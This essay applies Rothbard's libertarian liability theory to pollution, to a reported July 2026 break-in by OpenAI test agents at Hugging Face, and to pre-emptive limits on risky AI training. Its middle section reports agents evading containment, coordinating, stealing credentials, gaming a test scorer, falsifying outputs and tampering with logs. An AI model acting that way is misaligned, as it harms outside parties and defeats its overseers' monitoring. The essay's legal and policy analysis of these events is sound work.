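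Rothbard's followers treat climate change as a very large version of the thousand factories. In a Mises Institute article, a hypothetical Mrs Jones of Fort Lauderdale sues the oil company Chevron after her garden floods. Under the article's proposal, if Chevron caused 3.5% of the warming, it should pay 3.5% of the damage. But the suit would fail today, because even scientists who agree that people are the main cause of warming could not trace the flood to Chevron beyond a reasonable doubt. The article suggests that the prospect of such lawsuits could push the science forward until someone can prove the link.

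This position is more than an excuse for doing nothing, because it accepts that a company may owe damages for a small share of a large harm. But better science would not remove every obstacle to a claim. Much of the carbon blamed on oil companies comes from their customers' cars, and Rothbard would hold the car owner responsible, not the oil company. Emitters might also claim that they were there before Mrs Jones's house. If the proof takes fifty years, a court can award damages but cannot undo the warming.

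In *A Response to Matt Zwolinski's Libertarianism and Liberty Essays on Libertarianism.org*, Lester (2014) argues that allowing pollution and prohibiting it both impose on somebody. He therefore rejects the search for the guilty party and applies his general rule of minimising impositions. That rule would justify restricting the thousand factories if the restriction imposed less on them than the cancers imposed on the patients.

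### All risks or none

Invisible gas may harm someone, but so may cars and aircraft. In *Six Reasons Libertarians Should Reject the Non-Aggression Principle*, Zwolinski argues that the principle must permit all such risks or none. He borrows an example from David Friedman in which a man puts one bullet in a six-shot revolver, aims it at your head and pulls the trigger. Most people distinguish this from driving by the size and likelihood of the harm, the importance of the activity and whether there is a safer alternative. Zwolinski says these considerations don't matter under an absolute ban on aggression.

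Smith, in *Defending the Non-Aggression Principle*, replies that the revolver is a threat, so people may defend themselves as soon as somebody points it at them, even if it turns out to be empty. Smith considers a plane crash an accident, and says that people who fear one can move house and do not own the airspace that planes use. Rothbard had reached a similar conclusion in 1982. He rejected the old legal maxim that whoever owns the soil owns everything above it up to the heavens, and argued that a farmer owns only as much of the air as he needs to enjoy his land. A plane high above him therefore does not trespass, though a very low flight might and a noisy one could be a nuisance. If a plane crashed on his house, strict liability would apply. Block and Block similarly left nuclear power stations out of their ban on bombs.

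This is a reasonable account of threats, and it shows that Zwolinski's two options are not the only ones. However, Smith's advice to move house is odd coming from a defender of property rights, since the householder may have been there before the airport. The distinction between threats and accidents also fails to settle some cases of dangerous behaviour. Suppose a man fires a rifle into a wood for fun, knowing he has a 1 in 6 chance of hitting a walker he cannot see. He threatens no one in particular, and any death would be unintended, but most people would want to take the rifle away from him.

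Barnett's test might allow that, because an act can tend towards a killing "in some substantial degree" without anyone intending it. But someone has to decide whether 1 in 6 is substantial, and whether 1 in 6,000 is. Rothbard cannot rely on this wording and also maintain that nobody can measure risk. The same question will arise with an AI training run that might kill everyone but probably won't. Lester, in another reply to Zwolinski, says that playing Russian roulette with someone else's head is aggression because the risk is so serious, so he openly treats aggression as a matter of degree.

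Mises Wire's *Zwolinski on the NAP* proposes that convention should decide how much smoke or danger counts as harm, and says Rothbard left that question to the understanding that prevails in a society. Rothbard did write that residents of a noisy city must put up with a reasonable amount of noise. But the same article denies that custom has any authority of its own, giving the example of a tribal custom of murdering everyone over six feet tall. If convention did settle which risks are aggression, a society that came to regard a factory's invisible gas as too dangerous could forbid it before anyone had proved harm, and Rothbard would lose his argument against regulation.

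### Borer and Block

In *Risking Aggression*, Kris Borer accepts that everything we do might violate somebody's rights. He imagines a man who will become the owner of a house at noon but has no watch. As the shadows lengthen, the man becomes more confident that the house is his, but he can never be certain. Borer thinks it would be absurd to keep him outside forever, so the man may go in but must accept punishment if he was too early.

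This works for a house, where a mistake does little harm and the seller can sue. As a general rule about risk, it permits any gamble with other people's lives, provided the gambler answers for the losses. The threat of punishment would hardly deter someone whose failed gamble would leave nobody alive to punish him. In the revolver example, by contrast, Smith could stop the man before he pulled the trigger.

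Block (2010), in *Rejoinder to Borer on the NAP*, declined to discuss uncertainty, calling it a subject for "advanced libertarian theory", and preferred to assume that everybody knows the facts. He was more worried that Borer made justice depend on what each victim wants. Borer had argued that the non-aggression principle cannot rank a 50% income tax as less bad than a 100% one, since a taxpayer might want to lose everything to show how evil the state is. Block replied that the law must be objective, and that two punches are worse than one even if some victim might secretly enjoy the second.

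Block's position on emergencies is also clearer here than in his original article. If the Martians demand the death of an innocent person, he would let a hero kill that person, then thank the hero and put him to death. One footnote is about a government that would use taxes on legal drugs to destroy the earth. If there were no other way to prevent this, Block would keep drugs illegal, to "reduce the violations of the NAP as much as possible". That is close to Lester's rule for minimising aggression, which Block rejected in their later dispute. Applied to the thousand factories, Block's reasoning could justify a tax or even a ban, since 200 killings a year are surely worse violations than a tax on gas. Rothbard would still require each patient to prove which factory had harmed her.

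## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: restitution for harm done by AI agents

Under Rothbard's rules of proof, the cancer patients lose because nobody can trace one person's illness to one factory. A computer break-in usually leaves better evidence. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a task by taking actions on a computer. Absolutists don't object to making a wrongdoer pay for harm already done, so their remedies ought to work better here than against a danger that has not yet hurt anybody.

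OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, found a way to exchange messages, and searched other companies' machines for the answers to the test. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". In its longer technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took passwords, four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data.

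OpenAI also let in outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and 700 of them joined the attack. The most common reason for joining was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The investigators took no payment, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July.

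### Whether it was an invasion

Rothbard's law protects people and property from physical invasion, and no one entered a Hugging Face building. The agents sent signals to machines that their owner had connected to the internet to receive signals from strangers. Rothbard's rule for radio waves and other intrusions that the senses cannot detect would require Hugging Face to prove harm.

California's highest court reached a similar result in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former employee had sent critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff, and the company sued him for trespassing on its computers. Intel lost because the emails neither damaged the computers nor stopped them from working properly.

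Hugging Face has a better case than Intel had. A radio wave leaves the farmer free to use his field as he likes, whereas the agents made someone else's servers carry out their commands. A man who takes a parked lorry, makes a delivery and returns it undamaged has still used another person's property without permission. Hugging Face also had to investigate the attack and replace stolen credentials. A follower of Rothbard can therefore call the break-in an invasion without stretching the word very far.

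Whether the agents trespassed depends more on permission than on their physical effect on the servers, because every ordinary visitor to the website also makes its servers do some work. Some of the credentials the agents used belonged to Hugging Face's customers, who had exposed them on the internet. But exposing a credential does not invite others to use it, and a customer cannot give away more access than Hugging Face gave him. OpenAI's agents had used other people's credentials on the site as early as May, but OpenAI could not claim a right from this prior use, because nobody can homestead a machine that already has an owner.

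A claim for the stolen files is harder to justify. Kinsella and many other followers of Rothbard deny that anyone can own information, since copying it leaves the original in place. On their view, the agents wronged Hugging Face by using its servers, but not by copying its code. Rothbard also thought that nobody owns his reputation, because it consists of other people's opinions. The company therefore could not claim for customers who lost confidence in it and left, although for a business that stores other people's work this might well be the largest part of the loss.

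### What the logs prove

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. Its own investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. This evidence meets Rothbard's demand for strict causation because it shows, without relying on statistics, that these agents entered these machines. OpenAI's public admission on 21 July removed most of the remaining doubt, so Hugging Face could probably prove who was responsible even beyond a reasonable doubt.

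A plaintiff who had only the agents' own logs would have a weaker case. The agents tried to make their cheating look legitimate, partly by tampering with records. Greenblatt reports that more than 7% of the transcripts contained falsified outputs, though the ones the investigators saw were tests that were easy to notice. The agents also altered some logs, but the investigators saw no successful change to the source of the transcripts. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) adds that some activity went unrecorded and that the investigators used other AI agents to help read the rest. If a more capable agent managed to rewrite its records, Rothbard's standard of proof would protect its developer from paying for the harm.

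Rothbard puts the burden of proof on the plaintiff, but the defendant holds most of the evidence. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done. An American court can order a company to produce such records. In *For a New Liberty*, however, Rothbard condemned compulsory testimony as a form of involuntary servitude, so under his rules Hugging Face might only be able to ask for them. OpenAI published a good deal voluntarily, but a developer that expected to lose in court would have a reason to publish nothing.

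All the agents in the break-in belonged to OpenAI, so Hugging Face would not have to divide its damages among many defendants, as the victims of the thousand factories would. Nor would it have to work out which of the roughly 700 agents did what, even though Greenblatt estimates that one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. If agents from two developers had joined in the same attack, Hugging Face would have to work that out.

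### Tool, employee or animal

Rothbard's ban on vicarious liability is the hardest of his conditions to apply, because by every account nobody at OpenAI directed the break-in. If his followers cannot identify an aggressor, Hugging Face has nobody to sue under his theory, even though its injury is proven.

Absolutist libertarians might say that the agents were tools, and that a person is responsible for what she does with a tool even if she meant no harm. The responsible person would then be the engineer who started the test. Rothbard would have made a storekeeper pay for shooting a policeman he mistook for a rioter, though the engineer, unlike the storekeeper, threatened no one. She may not have designed the model or chosen its safeguards, and she probably could not pay for the damage, so Hugging Face would have to rely on OpenAI having promised to cover her. The comparison is also strained,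 because an ordinary tool such as a hammer does not keep working for days and choose new targets.

The agents behaved more like employees. They divided up the work and asked each other for help. One noted in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed that against its goal of solving the task. If a human employee had done this without orders, Rothbard would have let Hugging Face sue only the employee, not the company. But an AI agent owns nothing, so Hugging Face would recover nothing. A developer's liability would also shrink as its agents became more independent and more dangerous to other people.

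An absolutist has good reason to reject the comparison between AI agents and employees. Rothbard excuses the employer because the worker is a separate person who owns himself, agreed to a wage and can pay for the harm he does. None of this is true of OpenAI's agents. If an AI system owned itself and its earnings, it might be fair to treat it as an employee, but then its developer could not own it.

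That leaves Rothbard's rule that owners are responsible for what their dogs and cattle do. A dog is property, moves about without instructions and has no money, and its owner is liable even if he did not tell it to bite. Under this rule, Hugging Face could collect from OpenAI as the agents' owner, without finding a guilty engineer or claiming that a corporation acts. Rothbard did not explain why a man should be liable for his dog but not for his hired driver. The best explanation is that the driver is a person and the dog is not, and on that basis today's agents should be treated like the dog.

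The rule is less helpful when the developer is not the one using the agent. If Rothbard's treatment of car fumes applies, a customer who set an agent to work might be liable for what it did, while a developer who let anyone download a model might not be, like an owner who had given a dog away. OpenAI had built these agents and was running them itself, so here it makes no difference whether liability falls on the developer or the user.

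Shareholders' liability is also limited, normally to what they invested. In *Power and Market*, Rothbard called this protection an illegitimate privilege where a corporation injures strangers, but he thought such injuries were too small a part of corporate debts to matter much. That is a fair judgement about a break-in that costs $1 million. If a company's agents did more damage than the company was worth, a consistent follower of Rothbard would have to let the victims pursue the shareholders' own savings.

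Once Hugging Face has an owner to sue, strict liability would spare it from having to show that anyone was careless, although it probably could. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and staff traced it to the hacking test but advised that the run did not have to stop. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* suggests a negligence claim based on OpenAI's choice to disable safeguards in an environment that could not contain the agents. It also quotes Tabarrok, who called the costs that a laboratory's test imposes on outsiders "a classic externality".

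### Two teeth for a tooth

Neither company has published a figure for the loss, so suppose it was $1 million. In *The Ethics of Liberty*, Rothbard argues that a criminal loses his own rights to the extent that he has taken away someone else's. A thief must therefore return what he stole and then lose the same amount again, a rule Rothbard calls "two teeth for a tooth." Hugging Face could claim $1 million as restitution and up to another $1 million as punishment, for a total of up to $2 million.

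This is a maximum, and the victim may ask for less. Rothbard rejected deterrence as a measure of punishment because he thought it would justify severe penalties for shoplifting, which tempts many people, and mild ones for murder, which most people would not commit anyway. Deterrence could also justify punishing an innocent man, as long as the public believed him guilty. On his theory, any penalty above the proportionate one is a crime against the offender.

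Even the second million is doubtful. It makes sense for a thief, who chose to take someone's property. The owner of a dog that bites a postman made no such choice, and most people would expect him to pay the medical bills but not to be bitten in return. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Delangue himself as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" at OpenAI. An absolutist who treats the agents as animals should probably stop at $1 million.

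Hugging Face has asked for far more than that. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* that Delangue wanted the agents' records and $100 million worth of computing power to develop better defences against such attacks, and that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. A court that followed Rothbard could not award this sum unless Hugging Face had lost at least $50 million. But the two companies may settle on any figure, since OpenAI would be giving up its property voluntarily.

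### Weil's additional hundred million

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, would let a court award a sum of that size. In a 2024 article on tort law and catastrophic risk from AI, he argued that ordinary damages cannot deter a developer from risking a disaster it could never pay for. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a test with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million. But the developer can lose no more than it owns, so it expects to pay only $100,000, a thousandth of the expected harm. If the disaster killed everyone, the developer would pay nothing, because no one would be left to sue.

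Weil proposes collecting damages while there is still someone to sue. When a system causes a smaller harm that reveals a risk of a much larger, uninsurable one, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. In this example, the developer would owe $1 million for the break-in and another $100 million for the risk of catastrophe. The penalty would need to be higher if most such tests did no visible harm. If only one dangerous test in ten led to a lawsuit, it would have to be $1 billion for developers to expect to pay $100 million per test.

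An absolutist has several reasons to reject the addition. Hugging Face lost $1 million, and the other $100 million would pay for an injury that nobody suffered. If running the test wronged everyone it endangered, the compensation belongs to them, and split among eight billion people it comes to about a cent each. Few would go to court for a cent, and Rothbard would not let one plaintiff sue for people who had not joined her. He also denied that anyone can measure a risk like this one.

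Measuring the risk is also hard for people who are not absolutists. A jury that put the chance of a $10 trillion disaster at 1 in 1,000 would add $10 billion to the award, while one that put it at 1 in 10 million would add $1 million. Delangue told an audience in November 2026 that he put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero, so the victim might not testify in favor of a large award. OpenAI says that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. A court would have to decide whether to base the award on the model as OpenAI tested it or as the public would use it.

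Weil can answer that awarding nothing is also an estimate, and that courts already award damages for uncertain future losses. His point about incentives is hard to rebut, because a $2 million bill gives a large developer almost no reason to change its tests. An absolutist could reply that OpenAI did change them. It withdrew the model responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs, which presumably cost much more than any court following Rothbard would have awarded. Self-interest and embarrassment may therefore deter developers more than damages do. But these motives worked here after a break-in that became public, and Weil worries about a disaster that would leave no chance to learn.

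### The law at the end of 2026

American courts mostly apply older laws to AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center welcomes Florida's suit in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* and insists that "No law has an AI exemption." But some older laws fit AI agents badly. Mondaq points out that the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent, and no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face.

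Plaintiffs in other cases treat chatbots as defective products. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a suit in which the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, accuse OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes similar claims and also names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defendant. Rothbard would approve of suing Altman personally if he had directed the wrong. In Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, the law professor Robin Feldman says such cases depend on whether AI models are more like libraries or active advisers. That question hardly arises for agents that break into a computer.

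A new European Union directive on defective products treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Manufacturers are liable under it only to natural persons, so a company like Hugging Face could not use it.

Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". An absolutist can welcome this rule, whatever he thinks of legislatures, because it agrees with Rothbard's view of harm done by dogs. The rule does not make developers strictly liable, since a plaintiff still has to show that they broke some other law.

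The first test may come from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit that sued OpenAI on 29 September over the break-in. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST relies on a state law against entering computers "knowingly and without permission", and cites section 1714.46 to prevent OpenAI from blaming its agents. A court may still ask who at OpenAI knew. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants no damages, only an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without authorisation. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

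An absolutist cannot object to the order itself, because OpenAI has no right to enter those systems, but he would object to LASST as the plaintiff. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. The absolutist would reply that the agents did not touch its property, and that choosing to spend money in response to a violation of someone else's property does not create a claim against the violator. LASST also cites attacks on Australian government websites. A follower of Rothbard would struggle to say who could sue over those, since he thinks the state has no just title to anything.

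Hugging Face has the strongest claim but does not want to bring it. *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026) reports that Delangue, in a CNN interview, called the attack a crime and said that existing law should hold companies responsible for such mistakes. But he added that Hugging Face, with about 200 people, had neither the means nor the wish to fight the largest AI developers in court. Nvidia, which agreed in September to buy Hugging Face, has the means, but it sells chips to OpenAI and may not want to sue a customer.

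Rothbard would say that Hugging Face may drop its claim for any reason, including the cost of a lawsuit. This is a reasonable rule for a dispute between two companies. But other companies also have an interest in whether OpenAI's agents break out again, and under Rothbard's rules they have no claim until the agents attack them too.

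## A dangerous AI training run: what may be done before any harm

Hugging Face could name the servers that OpenAI's agents had entered, but people who think a training run might kill them have no such evidence, because the developer has not hurt anybody yet. If the run killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue, so an absolutist who wants to prevent that has to act beforehand. He may use force only if the run already counts as aggression.

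### Whether risking a life is theft

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt advanced AI development, argued in 2023 that strict libertarians can tell developers to stop without giving up their principles. His essay on "apocalypse insurance" starts with a neighbour whose factory spreads lead dust. A common libertarian answer is that the owner must pay for the damage, and if the damage might exceed his wealth, he needs insurance. Suppose a hundred people each run a 1% risk of causing damage worth ten times what they own. If each puts a tenth of his wealth into a common fund, the fund will on average cover the damage. Soares calls taking such a risk uninsured "just theft with extra steps", because the risk-taker keeps the profit if all goes well and leaves his neighbours with the loss if it does not.

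Ordinary insurance would not work for extinction, because nobody would be left to claim on the policy. Soares therefore wants developers to pay everyone they endanger in advance for the risk to their lives. One reader correctly objected that a policy that pays out beforehand is not insurance. This does little to weaken the argument, because the developer would be buying consent, which libertarians think makes almost anything permissible.

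The word "theft" is a bigger problem. A thief leaves his victim with less than she had, but someone who endangers her without hurting her takes nothing from her. In the discussion under his essay, Soares spoke of "probabilistic theft", conceding that the taking may never happen. His argument is strongest against a person who causes a disaster he cannot pay for, but libertarians already hold that person liable.

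If a training run were theft, its victims could stop it by force, as an owner may stop a burglar. Yet Soares says he would prefer a world in which people refused to trade with developers who had not paid. He doubts the world can organise this, so he advocates a state-enforced shutdown, and he says he turns to governments "as a last resort". An absolutist can join the refusal to trade, but he could support the shutdown only if the runs it stopped were aggression, and even then he would object to the taxes that paid for it.

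### The poisoner next door

Another reader answered Soares by citing Rothbard's warning against using force to stop remote threats. In the chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty* that appeared as Mises Daily's *The Right to Self-Defense*, Rothbard says that a threat justifies force only if it is "palpable, immediate, and direct". If people could use force against "vague and future" threats, he argues, they could excuse any tyranny. The reader thought extinction risk was inherently vague and future, but saw this as a problem for Rothbard's theory rather than for the worry about AI.

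Rothbard's examples are less like a training run than they may seem. In the 1920s, supporters of Prohibition argued that drinking made crime more likely. By the same reasoning, he says, a government could force everyone to take vitamins, since people who lack them become irritable and might commit more crimes. In both examples, someone still has to decide to commit the crime. Rothbard excuses a speaker who urges a mob to loot on the same grounds, because each member of the mob is free to refuse. An AI model could kill people without any person choosing to kill them, unless the model itself counts as a person. An absolutist has good reason to treat today's systems more like dogs than like people. Rothbard's fear of tyranny does apply to AI, however, because an official who may stop any computation he considers dangerous can stop almost anything.

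A third reader began instead with a neighbour, Bob, who plans to poison you. You overhear him discussing it, see a delivery labelled strychnine, and find a diary in which he works out when to add it to your food. The reader argues that a reasonable person would eventually be certain enough to use force. In a second case, Bob stacks dynamite on his own land beside your house, builds a small barrier to protect his own house, and insists that it is all for show. In a third, he builds a nuclear reactor at home or breeds antibiotic-resistant bacteria out of scientific curiosity, trusting his precautions too much. The reader thinks you may stop him even then, although he means no harm, and compares training powerful AI to building the reactor.

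Rothbard's followers might disagree with this reader even about the poison. Kinsella (2006), in *The Limits of Armchair Theorizing*, asks how immediate, credible and serious a threat must be before the law may punish it, and notes that a threat to kill someone now is more immediate than a threat to kill him in ten years. Bob's plan is serious and credible, but until he brings the poison near your food he has only prepared, which is not enough under the overt-act rule. That rule is acceptable here because you know about the strychnine and can refuse to eat anything he might have touched, but no similar precaution would protect you from an AI catastrophe.

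Libertarians disagree about whether a person may strike early when she will have no later chance to defend herself. Fegley and Dominiak hold that a wife who kills her sleeping husband does not act in self-defence, however likely he is to beat her again, because no attack is under way. In *Reply to Block on Property Rights and Gun Control* (2025), they quote Block's answer that the killing would be justified if it were her only way to avoid future beatings. An absolutist who wants to stop a training run could build on Block's answer, since those who fear extinction believe that nobody will be able to resist the finished system.

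The wife, however, knows what her husband does because he has already done it. No training run has killed everyone, and the developer can find experts who say that this one will not. Rothbard puts the burden of proof on "the person who employs the defensive violence". His rule for interrogators, who go free only if the suspect turns out to be guilty, would not help a person who stopped a training run, because a court can find out whether a suspect planted a bomb but not what a model that was never trained would have done. The person who stopped the run would therefore be convicted even if he had saved everyone.

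The reader who imagined Bob has a partial solution. A private board of inspectors might earn people's trust by condemning bad projects and approving sound ones. A reasonable person would consult the board before using force, and a developer that refused to explain its precautions would give people reason to think it dangerous. The board would then act somewhat like a regulator, without any statute. Rothbard, however, would not let anyone force a developer to submit to inspection, because in his system even a defendant in a criminal trial may stay away. He accepts that staying away harms the defendant's chances, but that is a much weaker claim than that silence is an attack.

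### Whether a model is a weapon

Block and Block say that a "doomsday" bomb able to destroy the planet is offensive in itself, and that people may therefore forbid it anywhere on earth. Their test applies before anyone has attacked, so it could allow a ban without an overt act. But it does not clearly cover an AI model, which also has defensive uses, such as finding weaknesses in software so that the owner can repair them, or watching a network for intruders.

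A defensive use is not enough, because the user must also be able to confine the harm to his targets. A developer that controls its model may be able to do this about as well as the owner of a bazooka, but one that does not control its model cannot, whatever it built the model for. The test would therefore allow controllable models and forbid uncontrollable ones, but people who disagree about the danger of a training run disagree about which kind it will produce.

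Block and Block might not apply the test to AI at all. They exempt nuclear power stations and laboratories that experiment with deadly viruses because these are not weapons. A training run resembles the virus laboratory, since people fear what might escape from it, not what its owners intend. The exemption is hard to defend when the worst case is everybody's death. It is also hard to apply to AI, because the same model may be an office assistant under one contract and part of a weapon under another. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* describes how Anthropic would not agree to a contract unless the Pentagon promised not to use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and how the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain threat.

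An absolutist cannot restrict the ingredients of a training run either. Block and Block call it absurd to outlaw stocks of copper, zinc and uranium because somebody might make a bomb from them, and the same argument covers advanced chips, most of which do harmless work. Elsewhere Block argues that two lawful acts can never add up to an unlawful one. If so, a developer that may buy chips and electricity may use them together for any training run. Fegley and Dominiak use this principle against Block's own ban on nuclear bombs. He allows people to live on earth and to own a bomb on Jupiter, so by his principle they may also own one on earth. Fegley and Dominiak are right to reject the principle as a general rule, since Bob may buy strychnine and may cook dinner for his neighbour, but may not put the strychnine in the dinner.

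### A price for the risk

One reader tried to calculate how much developers would owe if Soares is right that they must pay everyone in advance. The reader took a 0.38% risk of an AI apocalypse before 2100, a figure from forecasters with unusually good records, and valued the world at twenty years of its economic output, or about $2,000 trillion. The expected loss is 0.38% of that, or $7.6 trillion. Spread over 77 equal yearly payments, it comes to about $100 billion a year for all developers together, or roughly $12 a year for each person alive.

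The reader called this a vast underestimate because it leaves out the value of human life. The calculation values the world at only $250,000 per person. If each life counted for $10 million, the bill would be 40 times as large, or nearly $4 trillion a year. The probability matters just as much. Soares says that most people working on the problem see at least a 10% chance that AI will destroy a large part of the future's value. If the chance of losing the world were 10%, developers would owe $2.6 trillion a year even at the reader's original valuation. For comparison, the policy analyst Dean Ball valued Anthropic at $800 billion in his May 2026 Hyperdimensional essay *Before Leviathan Wakes*.

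At the other extreme, the reader calculated that anyone whose actions had a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe $1 million a year, and was unsure whether this was absurd or fair. Many biologists might have to pay. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss causes the same problem here as it did with the faint rumour of a terrible weapon.

There is no agreed probability to multiply. Another reader pointed out that people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief will each have their own, while those who rely on frequencies have no past extinctions to count. Soares suggested large prediction markets, but someone who bets on extinction cannot collect the winnings. A reader who knew the insurance business said insurers usually exclude war and nuclear accidents. An official who set the price instead could use it against any activity he disliked, and a strict libertarian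 in the same discussion thought this risk of abuse was reason enough to reject the scheme.

Consent is an even bigger problem for an absolutist. One reader would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but said that with $50 million in the bank he would not accept it for any sum. If endangering people without their consent is theft, then any one of eight billion people, rich or poor, can block the training run by refusing, like the one person who would not sign the contract to deflect the asteroid. The absolutist cannot override a refusal by paying a fair price, because he condemns a government that does the same to take a field for a flood wall. It is also doubtful that parents may sell their children's consent.

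The insurance scheme thus becomes a ban, and it would ban aircraft too. Soares mentions planes as a risk that people on the ground might reasonably accept for a very small payment, but airlines have not asked them. To allow planes and forbid the training run, an absolutist has to choose a numerical level of risk below which no one needs consent to impose it, much as a threshold deontologist has to choose a number.

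Soares would also let developers pay by borrowing against their future success, since a safe and powerful AI could make humanity immensely rich. A reader pointed out that a company planning to keep 10% of the universe and give everyone else 90% could offer 91% instead. The extra 1% would be worth far more than $100 billion a year, yet the company would spend nothing now and the danger would be the same. But requiring cash might prevent a project with a 0.38% chance of killing everyone and a 99% chance of creating a utopia. An absolutist objects to payment in shares of the universe for a different reason. Under the homesteading rule, the company does not own galaxies it has never used, so it cannot give them away.

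Soares said he was only trying to show that libertarians could consistently demand payment, not to design a workable scheme. He does show that a libertarian can complain about uncovered risks, but not that an absolutist can price this risk without either giving everyone a veto or taking that veto away by force.

### Hanson's near misses

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, worries less than Soares about a sudden catastrophe, and wanted a policy that would be useful if the risk is high and cheap if it is low. "Foom" means a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so fast that its owners lose control before they notice anything wrong. Because many things have to go wrong together for that to end in extinction, Hanson expects many near misses for each such disaster, such as a system that tries to hide its plans and fails. Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability* proposes that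 courts make developers pay heavily for near misses, so that they would also take more care to avoid the worst case.

Hanson would apply strict liability, as courts do to people who use dynamite or keep tigers, and would require developers to carry insurance. His formula for damages is D = (M + H) × F^N. H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed sum above zero, and F is a multiplier greater than 1. N is the number of the following conditions that helped to cause the harm:

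1. The system was improving itself.
2. It acted as an agent.
3. It could do a wide range of tasks.
4. It deceived people intentionally.
5. Its owner monitored it negligently.
6. Its values changed greatly.
7. It fought its owner for control of itself.
8. It stole other people's property.

A court might find five of the eight conditions in the Hugging Face break-in: agency, a wide range of tasks, deception, negligent monitoring and theft. Suppose the harm was $1 million and M is also $1 million. If F is 2, the developer owes $2 million × 2^5, or $64 million. If F is 3, it owes $486 million, and with all eight conditions it would owe about $13 billion. Hanson says people who accept the policy could argue over the values of M and F. Those values would largely determine the bill, since raising F from 2 to 3 makes it more than seven times as large.

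Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, said that he could see this regime "actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide. In a response to Hanson, also called *Foom Liability*, one writer first thought it would amount to a near-total ban, but on reflection preferred it to a pause and proposed that the most ambitious laboratories insure themselves against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Even the higher sum is only 0.005% of the $2,000 trillion in the calculation above, so the insurance would hardly cover an extinction, but it would give somebody with money at stake a reason to study the risks. One critic objected that liability is for harms, not risks, and that nobody had described a specific harm short of extinction for which a victim could sue, though OpenAI's agents have since provided an example.

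An absolutist could accept strict liability and the H in Hanson's formula, and perhaps an equal amount as punishment. He would reject the rest for the same reason he rejects Weil's punitive damages. Hanson later added that some of the money should go to a wider group than the victims, which makes the payment look even more like a fine. The absolutist would also reject compulsory insurance, because an uninsured developer has not invaded anyone. But he would let customers, lenders and landlords refuse to deal with one.

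### Defence associations

A defence association protects the rights of people who voluntarily join and pay it, in place of a state. Rothbard derives it from the right of self-defence. If a man may defend his property, he may also hire others to defend it or accept their help, just as he may hire gardeners or accept theirs. In a Mises Institute essay, Hoppe quotes Rothbard's two conditions for such firms. They must earn their income voluntarily, and they must not claim a compulsory monopoly over police or courts. According to the summary of *For a New Liberty* at Bet On It, police firms would sell subscriptions and hire courts to settle disputes between them.

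Hoppe thinks that insurance companies would be best at preventing harm. A company that insures a house against burglary saves money whenever it prevents one, and a dissatisfied customer can leave, unlike a taxpayer. The Voluntaryist's *The Private Production of Defense* reproduces his claim that insurers and their reinsurers together have far more economic power than most governments. Insurers might be effective against lesser AI disasters. If hospitals claimed for damage from a cyberattack, their insurer could refuse to cover any data centre that had not let in an outside inspector. But an insurer saves nothing by preventing a disaster that would leave no customers to make claims, which is why Soares wanted payment in advance.

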